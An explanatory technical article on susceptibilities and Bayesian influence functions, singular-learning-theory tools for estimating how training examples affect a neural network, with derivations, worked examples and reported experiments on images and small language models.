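# Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions as tools for choosing training data

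## What are data attribution, data curation and singular learning theory?

Training data attribution estimates how particular training examples affect a trained model's behaviour. Data curation is choosing which examples to train on, in what proportions, and how much each should count. Knowing how each example affects a model would provide a good basis for these choices. Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions are two recent attribution methods for neural networks. Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour.

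### Training loss and data weights

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its model weights, written together as w. Training looks for values of w that make the loss small. The loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how badly the network does on example i. For a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Ordinary training adds up these losses with every example counting once. A more general version gives each example its own data weight ρᵢ:

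training loss = ρ₁ℓ₁(w) + ρ₂ℓ₂(w) + … + ρₙℓₙ(w)

Much of data curation amounts to choosing the weights ρ. Filtering sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest at one. Mixing gives every example from the same source the same weight, so sampling computer code twice as often as before in effect doubles ρ for every piece of code. Reweighting can give each example any weight. The formula doesn't cover writing or buying new data, because the weights apply only to examples already collected.

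Reward models illustrate why choosing training data is hard. These networks score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people like, but they tend to score long or heavily formatted answers too highly. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trace this fault partly to the data. In open collections of human preferences, people chose the longer of two answers 56 to 63% of the time, and in models trained on such collections this mild imbalance becomes a strong link between length and score. They report that the usual industry remedy is to collect more comparisons and discard the ones that exemplify the bias. One team selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million.

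Discarding bad examples works well when a human or machine reader can identify what is wrong with them, but often the problem is harder to spot. The direct way to test an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and look for a difference, but testing every example in a dataset of a million would take a million training runs. Attribution methods try to estimate each example's effect from a single trained model.

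### The classical influence function and its failure

Statisticians have had such a method since the 1970s. Let ŵ be the trained model weights, and suppose that training has reached a minimum, so that the gradient of the summed loss (its slope in every direction) is zero. Let φ(w) be an observable, meaning any number that one can compute from the model weights, such as the loss on a test question. Now raise the data weight of example i by a small amount δ. The example pulls on the model weights with an extra force δ∇ℓᵢ, where ∇ stands for the gradient, and the minimum moves until the curvature of the loss balances the pull. The curvature is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss, and the shift in the model weights comes out as −δH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Multiplying by the gradient of the observable, and dividing by δ, gives the classical influence function:

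influence of example i on φ = −∇φ(ŵ)ᵀ H(ŵ)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ)

We can check the formula by hand on a small example. Fitting a single number w to the data 2, 4 and 9 by least squares, with loss ℓᵢ = ½(w − zᵢ)² for each data point zᵢ, gives the mean, 5. The Hessian of the summed loss is 3, so by the formula the influence of the 9 on w is (9 − 5)/3, or about 1.33. Raising the weight of the 9 from 1 to 1.1 should therefore move w to about 5.133. Refitting with the new weight gives 5.129.

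For neural networks, the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ may not exist. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, only the product ab matters, so doubling a and halving b doesn't change the output. If the target product is 1 and the loss is (ab − 1)², every entry of the 2×2 Hessian at a = b = 1 is 2. Its determinant is 2×2 − 2×2 = 0, so it has no inverse. Large networks have many flat directions like this, in which the weights change but the output doesn't. The Hessian's size is also a practical obstacle. It has one row and one column per weight, so for a model with 9 billion weights it would have about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries.

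Practitioners use approximations to get around both problems. Damping adds a small constant γ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, which makes the matrix invertible, but the result then depends partly on γ. EK-FAC, a standard approximation for large networks, replaces the full matrix with blocks built from much smaller matrices. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that EK-FAC introduces errors that remain no matter how much data is used to fit the blocks. They propose measuring influence without the Hessian, using a covariance over many nearby versions of the model.

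### The posterior and how to sample it

Those nearby versions come from Bayesian statistics, which works with a probability distribution over all possible model weights in place of a single best setting. One starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive, and multiplies it by how well each setting explains the data. The result is the posterior. When the loss is a negative log-probability, as it is for language models, the posterior has a simple form, with L(w) for the average loss over n examples:

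posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−nL(w))

If the prior gives two settings equal weight and their summed losses differ by 3, the one with the lower loss is e³, or about 20, times as probable. Flat directions cause no problem here because the distribution spreads out along them.

Nobody can compute this over every setting of a large network, and the question usually concerns one particular model anyway. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore used a local posterior, with a penalty on distance from the trained weights ŵ:

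local posterior(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²)

A larger γ keeps the distribution closer to the trained model. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss counts, and β = 1 is the ordinary Bayesian case. Kreer and colleagues point out that damping a Hessian is the same as adding this penalty to the loss, so Bayesian methods still require an arbitrary choice of γ. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose β and γ, even though both help define the distribution whose properties they measure.

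To draw samples from the local posterior, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It begins at ŵ and repeats a single step many times, with a small step size ε:

new w = w − (ε/2) × [nβ × (gradient of the average loss on a small random batch) + γ(w − ŵ)] + random noise of variance ε

The batch gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, as in ordinary training. The γ term pulls them back towards the trained model, and the noise keeps them from settling. After enough steps, the weights along the path serve as approximate samples from the local posterior. At each sample, the researcher can record the loss on every training example of interest and the value of any observable. Both attribution methods use these records.

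### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory also supplies a number for how tightly a solution constrains the model weights. Take a minimum of the loss and ask what volume of nearby weights has a loss within some tolerance ε of it (here ε is a tolerance, and no longer a step size). As ε shrinks, the volume V shrinks too, and the speed at which it does so is what matters:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

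The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The full formula sometimes has an extra logarithmic factor. Lau and colleagues illustrate the LLC with two losses that have two weights each. For the round bowl w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so dividing the tolerance by 16 divides the volume by 16. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, and the same cut in tolerance only halves the volume. Far more weight settings are nearly as good as the best one, so the solution constrains the weights less. Every second derivative of this second loss is zero at the minimum, so the Hessian contains no information about the shape of the valley, which the LLC describes well.

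A model is *regular* if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information, a standard measure of curvature, is never zero in any direction. For a regular model, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so they are *singular*, and their λ can be much smaller. λ also depends on the data, because changing the data distribution changes the shape of the valley around a given solution.

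The LLC estimate is λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the SGLD samples − loss at the trained weights ŵ), with β set to 1/log n. It measures how much the loss rises when the trained weights are perturbed. Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, for which theory gives the true value. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower LLC and better accuracy on test images, although the training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs.

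There is less agreement on how many samples a reliable estimate needs. Timaeus, the research group behind much of this work, reported in early 2025 that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements, even for large models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival way to measure volume, says that many epochs (full passes through the data) are needed. Consistent measurements can still be wrong, because repeated runs can all miss the same part of the distribution. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantees for SGLD may not hold for neural networks, which could cause a systematic bias.

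### Why a lower coefficient wins at equal loss

The LLC matters for training data because it helps to decide which of several solutions the posterior concentrates on. A rough argument shows how. Near a minimum ŵ, the factor exp(−nL(w)) stays close to its peak as long as the loss exceeds the minimum by less than about 1/n. The probability in that neighbourhood is therefore roughly the height of the peak, exp(−nL(ŵ)), times the volume of weights within a tolerance of 1/n, which is (1/n)^λ. Minus the logarithm of this product is the free energy:

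F ≈ nL(ŵ) + λ log n

Watanabe proved the proper version, which has further terms that grow more slowly than log n. Lower free energy means more posterior probability, so for two competing solutions A and B the comparison is a subtraction:

log odds of A over B ≈ n × [L(B) − L(A)] + [λ(B) − λ(A)] × log n

If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the solution with the lower LLC is more probable. With 10,000 examples and an LLC lower by 2, A is 10,000², or a hundred million, times as probable as B. If the losses differ, which solution is more probable can depend on the amount of data. Suppose A's loss is higher by 0.01 per example but its LLC is lower by 5. Then A holds most of the probability until n reaches about 4,200. After that, B does, because its lower loss outweighs its higher LLC.

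Since λ depends on the data, changing the data weights could in principle change which solution is preferred. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) aim to do this by computing the data weights that should raise the LLC of an unwanted solution.

All of this is a theorem about Bayesian learning, but large networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best understood method for singular models and lists SGD as a different method. SGD follows a path to one endpoint, which need not be where the posterior has most of its mass. Wang and Murfet write that the correspondence between SGD and Bayesian learning "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

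An experiment by Carroll and colleagues, cited in *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), gives this idea some support. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to solve small regression problems from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general method with a lower estimated LLC, and later moved to a memorised solution with a higher one. If we treat more training steps as more data, this is the order in which the posterior would shift as n grew. The match is striking, but the task was synthetic and had two known solutions, so it is little evidence of how often a large model will follow the same order.

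Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions measure how averages over the local posterior would respond to a change in the data. But retraining on reweighted data with SGD produces a single network, so experiments have to test whether the measurement predicts that network's behaviour.

### Who built the tools, and why

Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. It said in its founding announcement that its research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. By early 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year, and was developing susceptibilities.

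In June 2026 its founders and several of its researchers joined members of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute to start a larger nonprofit, led by the institute's Geoffrey Irving. They launched it as Sequent and renamed it Resolution two weeks later, partly after "resolution of singularities", a technique from algebraic geometry that Watanabe's theory relies on. In July Coefficient Giving awarded it a $160 million grant, of which $52 million is conditional on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution publishes openly by default, subject to a dual-use review, which considers whether safety research could also serve other ends.

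*You Are What You Eat* explains the motivation for this research programme. Two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and they may then behave differently in situations the data did not cover. Testing alone cannot rule this out. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that most methods for making AI systems do what people want work by shaping the training data, whether developers fine-tune on chosen examples or train on human preferences. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how it generalises. They worry that a shortcut that complies with human wishes on most training inputs may be simpler than the intended behaviour. By the free energy formula, the posterior could then concentrate on the shortcut even when unlimited data would single out the right solution.

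They consider two replies. The first is that trial and error has brought machine learning this far without much theory and may be enough for alignment too. They answer that tinkerers built the first steam engines, but thermodynamics became necessary once pressures rose and accidents followed. Hoogland (2025) draws the same parallel in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. The second reply is that the link between data and structure may be too complicated to understand in the detail that safety needs, which they grant is "quite plausible". The steam engine comparison is a fair argument for wanting some theory, but it gives no reason to think that singular learning theory is the right one. Evidence for that has to come from interventions on data that work as predicted.

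### Capability gains and changes of behaviour

A method for deciding what a model learns from its data might also make the model more capable. A *capability gain* is better general performance for the same total compute, or the same performance for less. The total includes the compute used by the method itself, so a method that shortens training by a tenth but uses a fifth of the compute budget for measurement is a net loss. A *capability spillover* is a capability gain that results from safety work.

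Reweighting training data can change a model's behaviour without making it more capable. Wang and colleagues reweighted the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model so that it would rely less on style. They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that asks a reward model to pick the better of two answers. On its Hard questions, where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points. On the Easy questions, where style favours the better answer, it fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy changed by −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.4. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from about 45 points to 17, so the model still relied on style, but less than before. A developer may well want that change, but the model was no better on average at telling good answers from bad. To count as a capability gain, the reweighting would have had to raise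 accuracy across a broad range of tests, including ones it did not target, without using more compute than an ordinary training run.

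## How do the two tools measure a model's response to a change in its data?

Both tools depend on the fact that when one example's weight rises slightly, the posterior average of any observable changes at a rate equal to the negative of a covariance. Researchers can estimate that covariance by sampling the posterior for the current data, without retraining the model.

### Why the response is a covariance

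The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be above average together. To see where it comes from here, write the posterior with a data weight for each example, taking β = 1 for now:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−ρ₁ℓ₁(w) − ρ₂ℓ₂(w) − … − ρₙℓₙ(w))

The posterior average of an observable φ, written ⟨φ⟩, is a ratio of two integrals, A/Z. Z is the integral of the expression on the right over all model weights, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. A is the same integral with φ(w) as an extra factor.

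Now raise the weight ρ_z of a single example z. Differentiating the exponential with respect to ρ_z brings down a factor of −ℓ_z. The derivative of A, divided by Z, is therefore −⟨φℓ_z⟩, and the derivative of Z, divided by Z, is −⟨ℓ_z⟩. The quotient rule combines them:

d⟨φ⟩/dρ_z = −⟨φℓ_z⟩ + ⟨φ⟩⟨ℓ_z⟩ = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z)

This rate of change is the Bayesian influence function:

BIF(z, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_z, φ)

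The covariance has a minus sign because raising example z's weight in the training loss moves probability towards settings of the model weights near the trained model that do better on z. If those settings also tend to have low values of φ, then ℓ_z and φ have a positive covariance and the average of φ falls. When φ is the loss on a test question, a negative BIF therefore means the training example is helpful. At a different inverse temperature β, the same steps give −β Cov(ℓ_z, φ).

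The derivation does not require an inverse matrix, a large dataset or a well-shaped minimum. The result is exact for an infinitesimal change in weight and approximate for any larger change.

Physicists call the identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. How a system fluctuates when left alone determines how it would respond to a small push. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate it with a simulated magnet, a 20×20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They put a wall with a single gap down the middle and measured the covariance between one spin on the left and the total of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the spin's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Those covariances alone are enough to infer that something separated the two halves. Work on susceptibilities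 applies the same reasoning to networks, with training examples in place of the single spin and parts of the network in place of the two halves.

### Holding the total weight fixed

Raising one data weight makes example z count for more, but it also increases the total amount of data, which narrows the posterior. To separate the two effects, raise ρ_z by δ and then lower all n weights, including z's own, by δ/n. The total stays at n. Adding up the responses gives:

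change in ⟨φ⟩ ≈ −δ Cov(φ, ℓ_z) + (δ/n) × [Cov(φ, ℓ₁) + … + Cov(φ, ℓₙ)]

The sum in brackets, divided by n, is the covariance of φ with the average loss L. The change is therefore −δ Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L), and the rate is the susceptibility of φ to example z:

χ_z(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula by mixing a small fraction h of other data, such as code from GitHub, into the training distribution and differentiating with respect to h. In this version, the average loss on the new data replaces ℓ_z. The paper also divides by nβ, so that the score doesn't grow just because the dataset does. The susceptibility to a dataset is the average of the susceptibilities to its examples, so scores for single examples are enough to predict the response to any mixture of them.

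For a given observable φ, BIF and susceptibility differ by Cov(φ, L), leaving aside the factor of β. This difference is the same for every example, so the two tools rank the training examples identically. It also cancels in any reweighting that leaves the total weight unchanged, so both tools predict the same effect. Subtracting L is useful because susceptibilities then average to zero over the training data, and their sign shows whether an example raises φ more or less than a typical one does.

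### A worked example

Take a model with one weight w and four data points, 1, 1, −1 and 3. The loss on a point y is (w − y)²/2. With a flat prior, the summed loss is 2(w − 1)² plus a constant, so the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/4. The observable is the loss on a query point at 2, which is (w − 2)²/2. Suppose we make the point 3 count slightly more.

At w = 1, the gradient of the query loss is −1, the gradient of the loss on the point 3 is −2, and the Hessian of the summed loss is 4. The classical influence function therefore gives −(−1) × (1/4) × (−2) = −0.5.

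We can compute the BIF by setting d = w − 1. The query loss is d²/2 − d + 1/2, and the loss on the point 3 is d²/2 − 2d + 2. The variance of d is 1/4, the variance of d² is 1/8, and d and d² have zero covariance. So the covariance of the two losses is (1/4)(1/8) + 2(1/4) = 0.53125, and the BIF is its negative, −0.53125.

The extra 0.03125 comes from the posterior's width. Giving the point 3 more weight moves the mean towards the query, which accounts for the −0.5. It also narrows the posterior, which further lowers the average squared distance to the query. The classical formula omits this second effect because it tracks only the single best value of w. Raising the weight of the point 3 from 1 to 1.1 lowers the average query loss from 0.625 to 0.574, a fall of 0.051. The BIF predicts a fall of 0.053, about 5% too much, because a weight change of 0.1 is not infinitesimal.

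| Data point | Classical influence | BIF | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (either copy) | 0 | −0.03125 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.46875 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.53125 | −0.5 |

Even the two points at 1, which already sit at the mean, have a slightly negative BIF, because adding any data narrows this posterior. The susceptibilities leave out that effect. They match the classical influences exactly in this example because all four losses have the same curvature, so fixing the total weight also fixes the posterior's width. In a network the curvatures differ, so the match would not be exact.

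The width matters less with more data. If the dataset held 100 copies of each point, the classical influence would be −0.005 and the BIF −0.005003. Elliott and Murfet show more generally that, for regular models, the classical influence function is the leading term of the susceptibility, and the remaining terms shrink faster as nβ grows. Susceptibilities and BIFs therefore add little where the classical influence function is valid.

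The main argument for the two tools is that they still work on singular models. If we add a second parameter b that has no effect on any loss, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the Hessian has a 4 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. It therefore has no inverse, and the classical formula is undefined. The posterior of w is the same as before for any value of b, so the BIF is still −0.53125.

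Damping would fix the classical formula in this case. With a damping constant of 1, it gives −0.4. The local version of the BIF, which has the equivalent penalty, gives −0.42, so both values depend on the constant. A harder case is a loss that is very flat near its minimum but still rises. Suppose the only two examples have losses w⁴/2 + w and w⁴/2 − w. The summed loss is w⁴, whose second derivative at the minimum is zero. The damped influence of the first example on w is −1/γ, which depends only on the researcher's choice of γ. The posterior variance of w is about 0.34, so without a penalty the BIF is about −0.34.

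That number is sensible, but it describes an average. If the first example's weight rises by 0.1, the minimum moves from 0 to −0.29, while the posterior mean moves by only about 0.03. Retraining a single network with an optimiser will give a result closer to the minimum.

### Whole models and single components

In practice, the two tools differ mostly in their observables. Kreer and colleagues usually use the loss on a query example as the observable and let all the model's weights vary. Baker and colleagues look at one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

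To define an observable for a head, they split the model weights into v, the weights in the head, and u, all the others:

φ_C(w) = δ(u − û) × [L(w) − L(ŵ)]

Here δ is a Dirac delta, which is zero unless every weight outside the head has its trained value û. The observable therefore measures how much the overall loss rises when only the head's weights vary. As in the previous section, multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient, and varying only the head's weights gives an estimate for that head. The susceptibility is then roughly the rate at which the head's complexity changes as the data shift.

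The sign of a susceptibility suggests how a head affects the prediction of a particular next word. If variations in the head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on that word, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Disturbing the head then makes the word harder to predict, so the head presumably helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this *expression*. In the opposite case, *suppression*, the susceptibility is positive and disturbing the head makes the word more likely. These interpretations apply after subtracting each head's average score.

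The experiment used a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The scores had almost no correlation with the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) or with the change in loss after removing a head, so they measured something different from both. The same token could also have a positive score in one context and a negative score in another.

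The heads responded very much alike, however. In the first layer, a single pattern across heads accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the scores, and in the second layer for 99.1%. Whatever distinguishes one head from another, including the *induction circuit* that continues repeated sequences, must show up in the small remainder. This makes it harder to change one head without changing the others, because the differences between heads are the part of the signal that sampling noise most easily obscures.

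Apart from the subtraction of L and some scaling factors, "susceptibility" and "BIF" refer to the same quantity, and the choice of name is a convention. Elliott and Murfet treat the BIF as the susceptibility whose observable is the loss on one example. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, use "susceptibility" throughout, although their observable is always the loss on some dataset. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on square grids of occupied and empty sites, and measured its response to a change in the physical parameter that controls how densely the sites fill up, rather than to a change in a single example. Conversely, Kreer and colleagues note that the BIF can be restricted to a subset of the model weights.

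### Estimating the covariance by sampling

Nobody can compute these covariances exactly for a real network, so researchers estimate them with SGLD. Each run, or chain, starts at the trained weights ŵ and repeats the update step from the previous section.

Kreer and colleagues typically run several independent chains to cover more of the local posterior, and may discard the early steps of each one. If they keep T draws from each of C chains, they have N = CT sets of model weights. Recording the losses at each draw means running the network forward on all the training examples that they want to score and on all the queries. These forward passes are separate from the small batch that drives the SGLD step. The estimate is minus the ordinary sample covariance over the N draws:

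estimated BIF = −1/(N − 1) × sum over draws of [ℓ_z(w) − mean of ℓ_z] × [φ(w) − mean of φ]

One set of draws works for every pair of training example and query. Scoring 10,000 training examples against 100 queries with 1,000 draws takes 10.1 million forward passes and produces a million scores.

Estimating a head's susceptibility requires two chains. One moves only the head's weights and keeps the rest at their trained values, while the other moves all the weights and supplies the average of ℓ_z − L over the full posterior. The exact formula also contains a factor for the posterior density at the point where all the other weights have their trained values. Baker and colleagues don't estimate this factor, so all of a head's scores are multiplied by the same unknown constant. Later studies divide each head's scores by their standard deviation, which removes the constant but also any real difference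 in how strongly the heads respond.

Sampling noise limits how small an effect the estimate can detect. With N independent draws, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√N, or 0.03 for 1,000 draws. Consecutive SGLD draws are correlated, so the effective number of draws is smaller and the error is larger. Most training examples probably have little to do with any particular query, and a million noisy scores will contain many that look large by chance.

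The researcher also has to choose the step size ε, the inverse temperature β and the localisation strength γ. The step size affects how well the chain samples its target distribution. If it is too small, the chain hardly moves and the draws are nearly copies of each other. If it is too large, the chain settles into a somewhat different distribution, and running it for longer doesn't remove the error. β and γ change the target itself. In the four-point example, the BIF at inverse temperature β is −0.5 − 1/(32β), which is −0.53 at β = 1 and −0.81 at β = 0.1. Raising γ from 0 to 1 at β = 1 changes it from −0.53 to −0.42. Each of these values is correct for a different posterior, and experiments are needed to find which settings best predict the effect of retraining.

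### Scores for single tokens

A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the tokens. Covariance is additive in each argument, so the influence of one text on another is exactly the sum of the influences of each token in the first on each token in the second. The forward passes already produce the loss on every token, so computing these per-token influences requires no further runs of the model. Two texts of 1,000 tokens each give about a million token pairs.

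Kreer and colleagues computed such scores for Pythia-2.8B, from a family of open language models that researchers often use. Among the strongest links were "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". A reader would expect these pairs to be related, so the scores at least aren't arbitrary. But the pairs are selected examples, and they don't show how often the method links unrelated tokens.

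A token's score concerns its role as a prediction target. If its data weight is set to zero, the model is no longer trained to predict it at that point, but the token stays in the text and still helps to predict what follows. Reweighting a token therefore changes training less than deleting it does, and a per-token score doesn't predict the effect of deletion.

For their illustrations, Kreer and colleagues replaced covariances with correlations, dividing each covariance by the product of the two losses' standard deviations to get a value between −1 and 1. Without this step, examples whose loss fluctuates a lot can dominate every list. However, a correlation is no longer a rate of change. In the four-point example, the BIF between the query and the point 3 is 17 times that for a point at 1, but the correlation is only three times as large (0.99 against 0.33). Correlations are good for finding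 related examples, but deciding how much weight to give an example requires the covariance.

### When the estimate converges

The derivation above takes a fixed dataset and changes the weights on its examples. The theory of susceptibilities starts from an idealised case, in which L is the average loss over the whole distribution that the data came from. That distribution is unknown, so the scores must be estimated from a finite sample, and it matters whether they approach the ideal scores as the sample grows.

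*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the difference between the estimate and the ideal value tends to zero in probability as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. The result holds for singular models, and for observables confined to a component as well as ordinary ones. It requires some technical assumptions about how smooth the model is and how widely its losses can vary. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the average of the difference also tends to zero.

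The usual choice β = 1/log n meets both conditions. For a million examples, it gives β of about 0.07 and nβ of about 72,000. The theorem does not cover the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which has β = 1. A small β is necessary because random variation in the particular sample also affects the posterior, and lowering β weakens this effect relative to that of the underlying loss.

The result gives limited reassurance in practice, because in the four-point example the covariance tends to zero as nβ grows, so the difference could also tend to zero while the percentage error stayed large. The proof contains a finer comparison, in which the sample's effect on the leading terms is of order √β. With β = 1/log n, √β falls slowly, from about 0.27 at a million examples to 0.19 at a trillion. These figures omit an unknown constant, so they indicate the rate of improvement but not the size of the error.

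The theorem also assumes exact samples from the posterior, and Elliott and Murfet list SGLD as a further approximation that they don't address. Reweighting a particular dataset hardly requires the limit, because the covariance is already the exact rate of change for that dataset's posterior. The theorem is more useful for applying the scores to fresh data from the same source. In both cases, only experiments can show how good the sampling is for a given model.

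### Do the scores pick out meaningful patterns?

One way to check that susceptibilities measure something real is to see whether tokens with similar scores have anything in common. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Spectroscopy* for Pythia-14M, a very small model. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, along with the text before each token. For each token, they computed one susceptibility per attention head.

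They expected tokens with similar lists to appear for similar reasons. They break the statistics of text down into patterns, such as the choice between a capitalised word and a new line after a full stop. The susceptibility to a token is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns, and the weights depend on how far each pattern explains the token. Two tokens that follow their contexts for the same reasons have similar weights, so they should have similar susceptibilities. The reverse doesn't always hold, because tokens from different patterns can also have similar susceptibilities if the model hasn't learned to tell the patterns apart.

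The clustering method first standardised each head's scores and removed the response that all the heads shared. It then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets with many links inside and few leading out. This produced 510 clusters. Some contain a single token in one role, such as the exponent 2 in mathematics or the comma in a list of email addresses. Others contain different tokens with a common function, such as "thus" and "therefore". The method also separated different uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk that multiplies two variables and one that marks emphasis in formatted text, or a decimal point and a full stop.

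Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use widely, provided an outside comparison. These auxiliary networks break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. About half of the 510 clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, a model five times as large. The two methods have very little in common, since one perturbs the model weights and the other analyses activations, so this much agreement is decent evidence that the susceptibilities reflect patterns the models have learned.

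The unmatched half is harder to interpret. Those clusters might be noise, patterns the autoencoders missed, or patterns the two models handle differently. Noise seems unlikely to explain most of them, because the clusters as a whole stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities for the same tokens in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, many of these clusters, such as commas in email lists, are regularities of the text that almost any language model would pick up. Recovering them shows that the scores carry information about a token's role in its context, but it is much weaker evidence that raising a cluster's data weight would change the trained model by the predicted amount.

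## How well do Bayesian influence scores predict the effect of changing the data?

Kreer and colleagues compared BIF predictions with the results of retraining for a small image classifier and a very small language model. On images, the BIF did about as well as EK-FAC, the strongest classical approximation they tried, but on text it did only half as well. For larger models, they compared the two methods' speed and looked at some examples, but did no retraining.

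### The linear datamodelling score

Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes the model too little to detect, so researchers remove many at once. The standard measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). To compute it for a query, such as a test image, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict how high or low the query's loss will be. They then train a new model on that subset and record the actual loss. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual losses, which compares their rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

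Suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have influences of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0 on a query's loss. Adding these gives the subsets AB, AC, BD and BC predicted scores of −0.5, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. If the losses after retraining are 1.1, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.6, the predictions put AC and BD in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

LDS depends only on how the scores rank the subsets, so a method whose scores are all ten times too large gets the same LDS as one whose scores are the right size. The subsets in these tests also left out 30 to 90% of the data, a far bigger change than the infinitesimal one that defines the BIF. A high LDS is good evidence that a method can distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones, but it doesn't show how far to raise an example's weight.

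The published definitions of the metric also differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) ranks the subsets, as in the example above. The formula that Kreer and colleagues print ranks the queries within each subset and then averages over subsets. If their code follows that formula, a method could score well partly by identifying which queries are hard regardless of the training data.

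### The test on images

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC, gradient similarity and TRAK. Gradient similarity multiplies the gradients of the training example and the query, ignoring curvature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes TRAK as a less compute-intensive alternative to datamodels, which estimate influence by retraining on many subsets and fitting a regression to the results. TRAK treats the trained model as approximately linear, compresses its gradients with random projections and averages the scores over a few trained models.

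The classifier was a ResNet-9 with about 2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The influence scores came from one trained network, with 400 SGLD draws used for the BIF. Then 100 new networks were trained on random subsets of the training data, and their losses were recorded on each of 10,000 test images. The whole procedure was repeated with five random seeds.

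The BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC when the pool of training images was small and slightly worse when it was large, but the differences were within the margin of error. Both consistently beat gradient similarity and TRAK, although TRAK was run with only one trained model and might have done better with several. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF, because its approximate Hessian is quick to fit for such a small network.

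The BIF's lead on small datasets may come from its sensitivity to the full shape of the loss, which the Hessian only partly captures. Kreer and colleagues consider this explanation but can't rule out errors in EK-FAC's approximation or some more mundane difference.

The LDS also varied a lot between seeds, while the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity stayed close to each other within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss much of the true effect of individual examples. One possible cause is that the network that supplied the scores had trained for eight epochs, while the new networks trained for only one, and an example's influence can change during training.

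### The test on text

For the language test, Kreer and colleagues took a partly trained Pythia-14M and trained it further on 4,096 sequences from Wikipedia articles, each 1,024 tokens long. They aimed to predict the loss on 256 other sequences. They trained 100 copies of the model, each on a random half of the training sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
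| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

None of these scores is high. A rank correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variance in the ranks, and 0.11 for about 1%. If the standard deviations describe the spread over the 100 subsets, each average has a standard error of about 0.01, so the BIF's lower score is unlikely to be noise. The score of 0.110 was also the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Someone choosing data for a real training run would not have 100 retrained models for tuning those settings, so they would probably do worse.

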